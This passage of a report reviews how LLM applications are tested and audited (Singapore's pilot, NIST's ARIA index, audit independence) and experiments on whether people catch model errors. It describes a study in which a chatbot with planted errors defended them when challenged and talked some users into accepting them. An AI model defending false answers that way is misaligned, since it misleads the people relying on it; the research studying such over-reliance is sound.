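and more than half of the answers marked wrong are right. Sending the application another 100,000 questions would give a more precise estimate of the same misleading figure. To correct it, the tester has people grade a sample, uses the sample to estimate how often the grader errs in each direction, and adjusts the total:

(0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 5%.

This works only if the sample resembles the rest of the test and the people are right.

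Verify AI compared its grading models with human annotators and preferred the most consistent ones. It concluded that a model grader was workable but unreliable without such safeguards. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a grader could consistently make the same mistakes as the application.

Grading also seems to get harder as the stakes rise. In *Chatbot for Children and Youths*, a later Singapore case about an emotional-support application, the testers found automated scoring less reliable for emotionally or clinically complex replies. Artificial prompts also may not resemble what users actually type, as AI Verify Foundation noted when the health chatbot HealthHub AI was tested with 14 methods of attack.

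The hospital did not use a model grader because its summaries contained a fixed set of facts that simple rules could compare. The benefits office could similarly have a short program check the income limit in a draft refusal and an experienced caseworker read the reasons.

### From a pilot to a standing programme

The pilot led to voluntary guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies gave feedback in a consultation. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation had also made the pilot a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where deployers can keep working with outside testers. The emotional-support chatbot was one of the sandbox's cases.

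With a common guide, deployers may not have to invent their tests from scratch. But deployers following voluntary guidelines can choose which risks to test and whether to publish the results, so someone choosing between two products labelled "tested" may learn little from the label.

### Three levels of testing in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, designed its pilot to include ordinary people. Its programme is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks that stood in for more serious risks:

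- Discussing a television series without revealing the plot stood in for protecting confidential information.
- Planning meals around someone's diet stood in for the risks of personalised advice, such as harmful bias.
- Planning a trip stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

NIST (2025) tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, the applications received a fixed script of questions. In red teaming, people tried to make them break the rules of the task. In field testing, people used them to plan a meal or a trip, or to find out about a series, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

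The scripts were short; the meal planner's had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one from someone with a nut allergy and one asking for the food "the more raw, the better". For the red teaming, the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited members of the public for an online exercise in September and October 2024, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

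Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. They recorded, for instance, whether an answer was out of date, contained irrelevant material, or broke the rules of the task. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken the rules.

### How the index combines labels and ratings

NIST summarises this evidence in its Contextual Robustness Index. In the pilot the index covered one kind of risk, that an application does not reliably do what its intended use requires. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST arranges the data in a tree, where each branch summarises the ones below it. For the meal planner, the calculation goes as follows:

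1. Convert every annotator label and user rating to the scale from 0 to 10.
2. For field testing, average the annotators' scores across questions, which gives 3.56.
3. Take the median of the field testers' scores across questions, which gives 2.03.
4. Average 3.56 and 2.03 to get the field-testing score of 2.80.
5. Combine the red-teaming data in the same way, but with averages throughout, to get 3.39.
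6. Average the annotators' scores for model testing, where there are no user ratings, to get 6.30.
7. Take the highest of the three levels, 6.30, as the overall score.

The published examples fit this method. In each row of the table, the overall score equals the highest of the other three.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
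| TV application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. It is more useful to compare the levels of testing for a single application. The meal planner looked much riskier in the scripted test than in the field test, while the TV application looked riskier in the field test.

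Part of this disagreement arises because field testing includes user ratings and some annotator questions that model testing omits. On the five annotator questions that both levels share, the meal planner scores 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing, so its gap remains. The TV application scores 2.29 and 2.88, so most of its original gap came from the additional questions and the user ratings.

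Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. The field testers may have missed faults that annotators noticed in the scripted test, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The like-for-like comparison counts against the first explanation, since it uses only annotators' judgements. It can't distinguish between the other two, and eight prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion about either.

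Taking the highest score prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another, but it also means the overall figure can come from a small, noisy test. The result also depends on whether scores are combined using a median or an average. Field testers' scores for the TV application on five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which give a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. Using the average would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and make red teaming the riskiest level.

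Some of the detailed results are less informative than they look. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information. That question belongs to a category with only 65 annotations in the whole pilot. The index does not yet show its uncertainty, and Greenberg and colleagues consider it better for describing one application than for ranking several. The user ratings in the examples came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

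### Trusting an application and catching its errors

After each task, field testers rated the information they received and said whether they agreed with the statements "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST neither asked them to find an error nor gave them the means to check an answer.

The index excludes the trust and reliance statements but includes ratings of accuracy and satisfaction, so it can understate the risk of errors that users don't notice. Suppose a field tester with coeliac disease receives a convincing recipe that contains wheat flour. The annotator marks this as a fault, which raises the risk score. The tester doesn't notice the flour and rates the recipe as accurate and satisfying, which lowers the score. The error would therefore count for less than if she had noticed it,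 even though she is more likely to eat the meal.

NIST could use data it already collects to estimate roughly how often people notice errors. Field testers were asked whether the meal planner had given them information that conflicted with their diet, and annotators judged the same conversations. For the conversations where the annotator found a conflict, NIST could calculate how often the tester also reported one. Average scores cannot show this, because testers and annotators might have found conflicts in different conversations.

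Even then, the testers were not relying on the applications for a real meal or train journey, so the share might be different in real use. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so a low score would not have meant that an application was approved for use.

### Designing a test around the deployer's own question

NIST has since moved towards helping organisations design their own tests. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's objectives. In this method, "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

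For the benefits office, an event might be a morning when 30 caseworkers re-decide closed claims with the assistant's help, and a tool might be a form on which they mark each error they find. The data could show how well they detect wrong drafts. On 18 September NIST added the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people planning one.

This flexibility lets an office measure what matters in its own setting. But an office that doesn't want to know how many errors its caseworkers miss can leave that question out of the assessment, which is one reason to involve someone other than the deployer.

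### Who should do the testing

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as an independent assessment whose results are reported to those concerned. The Singapore tests met this definition only in part, because outsiders did the work but the results remained private. The paper also lists five possible arrangements for who should audit, each with a precedent in another field.

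| Auditor | Source of money | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm chosen by the company under audit | That company | Accounting firms |
| Government agency | Government, industry or both | US Food and Drug Administration |
| Industry body | Fees from member companies | British Safety Council |
| Non-profit organisation | Grants and donations | Rainforest Alliance |
| International organisation | Member countries | International Atomic Energy Agency |

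None of these guarantees independence. A government agency may audit a private bank well, but it has reason to avoid a scandal when it audits a benefits office in its own ministry. An industry body may understand the technology well but still hesitate to embarrass the members who fund the body.

Audits arranged privately between a company and an auditing firm are the easiest to start, and critics worry about them most. The auditing firm may lose its client if it reports serious faults, and the client usually decides what the firm examines. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) that the audit had covered only ready-made assessments for people early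 in their careers. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have assumed that the audit covered HireVue's other assessments too.

An honest auditor can give false assurance too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models, warns that an auditor can assess one system correctly but still misjudge the company's overall risk. The auditor may examine the product with the fewest problems, or whatever is easiest to document. At the benefits office, an auditor might thoroughly test drafts on simple housing claims while the worst errors occur in claims from self-employed people.

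Reputation protects the public from bad private audits only if somebody discovers them. This limits an argument that defenders of private auditing can make, which is that a firm that approves everything will lose its reputation and its approval will become worthless. An experiment with pollution audits in India suggests that this dependence on discovery is a serious weakness, but that it can be reduced.

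Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

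The auditors were still private firms, so the result suggests that who chooses, pays and checks them can matter more than whether they are public or private. Participants in the Singapore pilot asked for testers to be accredited. Accreditation could exclude incompetent firms, but it would not by itself stop a competent firm from favoring its client in its findings.

A government could copy the Gujarat scheme for applications like the benefits assistant by choosing the tester from a list, paying it from a levy on deployers, and asking a second tester to repeat part of the work. Repeating the work would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney again, because a language model may answer the same question differently and there is no legal limit for misleading drafts. The first tester would have to keep its test claims, the assistant's answers and a record of every component's version, and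 the office would have to keep those versions available until the second tester had finished.

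## Experiments on whether users can check a model's answers

Testers can measure how often the assistant's drafts are wrong, but not how many of the wrong drafts a caseworker would catch. To study whether people catch wrong answers, researchers run experiments in which they know which answers are wrong and vary what people see beside each answer, such as an explanation, a link or a warning.

### Noticing, checking and acting

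To reject a wrong draft for a good reason, a caseworker has to notice that it may be wrong, check it, and act on what she finds. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance, and review the experiments on each.

The process can fail at any point. A caseworker may doubt the income limit in a draft but have no time to look it up. She may look it up and misread the table, or find the right figure and sign the draft anyway because her manager wants the claim closed. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also distinguish trying to verify an answer from finding the error.

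All 18 studies in their table examine reliance. Six also examine verification and two also examine skepticism, but none examines all three. If a warning doesn't change people's decisions, a study that records only those decisions can't show whether people ignored the warning or took it seriously but couldn't check the answer. The remedies would differ, because people who never doubt an answer need a reason to check it, while people who doubt it but approve it anyway may need more time or a quicker way to check.

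Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. These warnings are also among the easiest aids for an organisation to add. But few of the studies took place in organisations advising their own customers or staff, and the results of the individual experiments make the overall findings less clear.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose mistakes

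In principle, an explanation should help people spot a wrong answer, because the argument for a wrong answer should be weak. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw answers from a fictional system called Theta, which was wrong on half the questions and whose text came mostly from ChatGPT. Theta's answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three links to sources, or with both the paragraph and the links.

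The supporting detail made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. Agreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The supporting detail also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

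Vasconcelos et al. got a better result with a different kind of explanation. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route to it highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. Solving such a maze alone is tedious, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly easy. When the researchers instead described the route in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small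 follow-up, the route turned blue after it illegally crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

The results of the two experiments are more compatible than they seem. A wrong route in the maze contained a visible mistake, whereas Theta's paragraphs usually gave fluent reasons for the wrong answer. A draft that reads "the claimant is not entitled because her income exceeds the limit" resembles Theta's paragraphs. One that lists each payslip it counted, with the total, is closer to the highlighted route, because a caseworker can see if a payslip is missing.

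### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Sources were more useful in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When answers came without an explanation, adding three links raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered their agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer. Its last two columns combine the results for two error rates, assuming people would behave the same way at both.

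| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, if wrong half the time | Overall, if wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers, but adding an explanation made people accept more of the right ones. By these figures, showing both leads to more right decisions than showing sources alone if the system is wrong less than about 43% of the time. A benefits office might still prefer sources alone if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than rejecting a correct draft.

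Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and 45 opened links on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long over each question. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because those who clicked were more careful to begin with.

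Even among those who opened a source, 63% gave the wrong answer, so an auditor who counted clicks as successful checks would be badly misled. People may also click more when they know someone is watching. In a preliminary study where 16 participants described their thinking aloud, the rate of opening sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and in explanations for only three of the twelve questions, so something else about those questions may have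 contributed to the difference.

### Warnings, coloured words and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compares three aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

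One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. For a third group, the researchers coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

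These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is how often people switched to right advice divided by how often they switched to wrong advice, so 1 means they followed both equally often.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
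| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With doubtful words coloured | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Colouring doubtful words and hiding the answer both helped people resist wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people less willing to accept right advice, although that drop could have been due to chance. Only the reminder clearly improved the ratio. That warning did better than the two more elaborate aids, so it is odd that Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

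The reminder's benefit is uncertain, however. Its effect was barely statistically significant on the logic questions (p = 0.04) and not significant on the jars. If none of the three aids had any effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Participants also saw the reminder only four times in roughly ten minutes, and the researchers doubt that it would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings that appear every time.

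The coloured words may have failed because they marked uncertainty about wording rather than facts. A model can assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" but a high probability to a false number. Participants who saw the colours also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, however, cites an experiment on searching for information in which highlighting reduced over-reliance. Readers can look up a doubtful figure in a product description, but a coloured word in a logical argument may give them nothing specific to check.

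The clearest experimental evidence against warnings comes from *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In the experiment, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two possible diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, they saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

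The warning did poorly, but the test was not well suited to showing a benefit. The students already took much less of the advice than people usually do in such experiments, so there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so following ChatGPT was not clearly a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction.

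Among students who kept their own diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference was just short of statistical significance. If it is real, the warning may have made some students think harder without changing their diagnoses, and an experiment that recorded only diagnoses would have missed this effect.

### Making people think first

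A stronger intervention makes it harder for people to accept advice immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it misidentified the ingredient to replace.

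In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the versions that forced reflection. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions and 27% in the forced-reflection versions. People without AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy considerably even with forced reflection. For the whole decision, which also included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

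Forced reflection did not improve results across all the meals either. People identified the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. They did much better with it when the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right, and the reported averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67%. An office that makes caseworkers enter a provisional decision before they see the draft should therefore expect them to reject more bad drafts but also some good ones.

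It is uncertain whether the forcing versions make users less satisfied. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that was not significant. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. If the benefits office chose between two screens by asking caseworkers which they preferred, it might pick the one that leads them to miss more errors.

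### Saying how sure the system is, and where it fails

One of the ordinary versions in the same experiment told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the one with only an explanation.

The wording of a model's doubt may matter more than a number. Blanchard and colleagues include a 2024 experiment in which a search engine answered medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or an impersonal equivalent. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises the result: people over-relied less on wrong answers, and the effect depended on the phrasing. But expressed doubt helps only if the system tends to be wrong when it sounds unsure. The same cautious phrase in every draft would be just another general warning. Blanchard and colleagues also cite work in which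 matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought it was and how accurate it was.

Descriptions of typical failures give people a more specific reason to check the output. In research that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people who knew where an AI system tended to fail were better at finding its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A caseworker at the benefits office might be told that drafts often miss income when a claimant has several employers, and could then check those claims closely and spend less time on the others.

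This may be the most promising kind of warning, but the evidence for it is limited, and the office must know its system's weaknesses. An update could also make the description of those weaknesses wrong, leaving caseworkers to check claims that no longer need checking. No study in the review compared topics where people might expect errors with topics where they wouldn't, so it is unclear whether users become more careful on their own when a question is about, say, medicine or money.

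### When a check is cheap enough to use

Vasconcelos et al. explain their results by the effort it takes people to do the task themselves, check the AI's work, or accept it. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. This accounts for the maze results and fits the results on sources in Kim's experiment, since opening a link takes less work than searching for the answer.

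The effort of checking does not fully explain over-reliance. The contradictions in Theta's explanations were on the screen and took almost no effort to check, yet people usually accepted the answers. They may never have wondered whether the answers were wrong, or they may have read too quickly to notice the contradictions. A reminder to verify and a 30-second delay each reduced over-reliance in at least one experiment, though neither makes verifying easier.

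Under the condition given earlier, whether a check is worthwhile depends on more than effort, and some aids change the other factors. A description of typical failures changes a caseworker's estimate of the error rate. The blue line in the maze made an error much easier to notice. A link mainly reduces the effort of looking, which helps little if the user cannot find the mistake from the linked page.

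Kim and colleagues cite research showing that popular language-model applications often make statements that their sources do not support, and sometimes invent the sources. The links in their own experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, so it shows the effect of sources only under good conditions. They suspect that worthless sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

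When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants were more confident in their final answers with links than without them (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Several said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible. Participants opened none of the links in about three-quarters of cases, so invented sources would probably have reassured many of them just as well.

A real source that doesn't support the model's statement is harder to catch than a dead link, which anyone who clicks on it will notice. Suppose a model drafts a refusal of a benefit claim because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and links to the current regulation. The caseworker opens the page, finds the same figure and signs the refusal. But the figure applies to single people and this claimant has a partner, so the quick check has made the caseworker more confident in a wrong decision.

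Placing the relevant passage beside the draft would save her a click but not prevent this mistake. Showing the rule's condition ("applies to single claimants") next to the fact from the file ("lives with partner") might help more. An auditor who tests source links should include some drafts with citations that are real but do not apply, because a test with only good citations could make the links look safer than they are.

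### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

People's decisions alone do not show how they came to accept an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people using a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine.

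The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers: a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 false details about the article and 20 about Copenhagen. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot's summary replaced "particulates" with "cells". If a participant challenged an error, the chatbot defended it. For the article and trip tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance by counting the planted errors that remained in the finished work.

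They then used software to group similar sequences of actions, looked for groups whose members had especially high or low scores, and found five patterns.

- People who over-relied on the chatbot copied whole paragraphs, often five or six times a minute, and seldom edited them. Others copied less and changed what they pasted.
- People who relied on it less often read the task carefully before asking for help.
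- In the ranking exercise, some over-reliant participants returned to the chatbot for every item. Others read its answer once and then worked on their own.
- When summarising the article, over-reliant participants moved quickly to large blocks of text, while others made small corrections to particular words.
- Some over-reliant participants paused, questioned the chatbot about its answer, and then accepted it.

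The last pattern, found in nine people, shows why it is useful to distinguish skepticism from verification. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." The participant had noticed a possible error but asked the same system to resolve it. A caseworker who types "Are you sure?" is doing the same, and an office that logs her question as a check would be mistaking skepticism for verification.

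Some of the other patterns are less informative than they look. Anyone who pastes a paragraph unchanged also pastes its errors, so copying and the measure of over-reliance overlap. If the chatbot had been right, pasting its text unchanged would have been an efficient way to work. The groups were also small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a system that predicts over-reliance. It would be unfair to discipline a caseworker because her mouse movements resembled those of seven people in this experiment, but a manager could reasonably check a sample of the letters if caseworkers often paste text unedited.

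Measuring how much of a model's text people keep also doesn't establish whether they rely on it too much. Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to write about a short story, with or without an AI suggestion. They compared every text with the same suggestion to separate its influence from the overlap that occurs when people write about the same story. People who saw a complete suggested answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. But the researchers had made sure the suggestions contained no mistakes, so the overlap shows influence and not over-reliance.

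### From a short experiment to a working day

Researchers plant errors so that they have enough to study, but this makes errors unusually common. Someone who gets a wrong answer to every second question has more reason to stay alert than a caseworker who has signed forty good drafts in a row. The experiments can compare one interface with another, but their percentages do not predict how many errors an office will miss.

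Another difficulty is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and even the study by Liu and colleagues, published in 2026, used GPT-4. If newer systems contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer clues that an answer is wrong. A study that compared screens using an older model may then overstate how well people can spot errors without consulting another source.

Short tasks also leave out boredom, habit and experience. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* took a median of 9 minutes and 44 seconds and could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents for right answers. A caseworker has more reason to care about a claimant's rent, but she also has a queue of other cases, so she might do better or worse than the participants did. She can usually consult a colleague or a handbook, whereas Kim's participants were not supposed to search the internet, so some of their over-reliance may reflect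 the lack of a better way to check.

Paid participants may use their own AI to check a model's answers. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their original 54 participants because they appeared to have used outside tools despite instructions not to. If researchers miss such participants in other studies, they may credit people with catching errors that a second model found.

Physicians trained in AI literacy can still be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial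 cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

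## Trials of people making decisions with a model's help

Most of the experiments on checking compared different ways of presenting an answer. To find out whether a model helps people make better decisions, researchers also need a group without one. Many such trials are medical, partly because doctors can settle the right answers in advance.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose a health service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

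Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know that answer, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

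When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

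The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. Only 43% of all choices were right, and participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In a public summary, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing where to go for help, which probably matters more to someone who is ill.

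The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 each. The scoring also favoured long lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched. People named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named five would have had more chances of a match. The gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% may therefore overstate how much better the models were.

### Where the right answer was lost

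The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where people and models failed each other.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Relevant condition came up in conversations with people | Chose the right service when given the full scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
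| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half the people who saw a relevant condition named one.

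Part of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

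People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named at the end, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Participants needed a way to tell which suggestion fitted their symptoms. Telling them to trust the chatbot more would have helped little, because most of its suggestions were wrong.

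In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) observed a patient with long-standing neck pain asking GPT-4 for help while a doctor watched. The patient thought a suggestion of ibuprofen seemed right, but the doctor objected to taking it constantly. The doctor also had to supply a better description of the symptoms, and reported that checking the answers took more effort than diagnosing without the model. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests why a patient may be unable to act on a warning to check the answer.

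### Exam scores and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting such failures without recruiting 1,298 people. In the first, they gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. Scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

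They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right service 57.3% of the time. The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. The simulated results were only weakly related to people's choice of service, and unrelated to whether people named a relevant condition.

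Simulated patients may be too cooperative. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases and found that ordinary simulated dialogue changed their accuracy by no more than six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. Simulating biased patients may be a more realistic test, but no human patients took part, so it is unknown whether these simulations would have predicted the results Bean and colleagues got with people.

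The benefits office would have the same problem if it chose its assistant by a written test on the rules. A high score would show that the assistant can apply a rule to a complete set of facts, but a caseworker may enter only some of the facts and then misread the answer.

### Newer models, and models that ask questions

The models Bean and colleagues tested are now several generations old. They accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people would do better with them. Commenting on the trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Sumant Ranji also expects models to improve and regards their performance in real-world triage as the decisive test.

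More medical knowledge could improve the choice of service, where the models working alone were right only 56.3% of the time. It could do much less for naming conditions, where they already succeeded in almost 95% of cases. Improvement there would have to come from the conversation, for instance if the model asked about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

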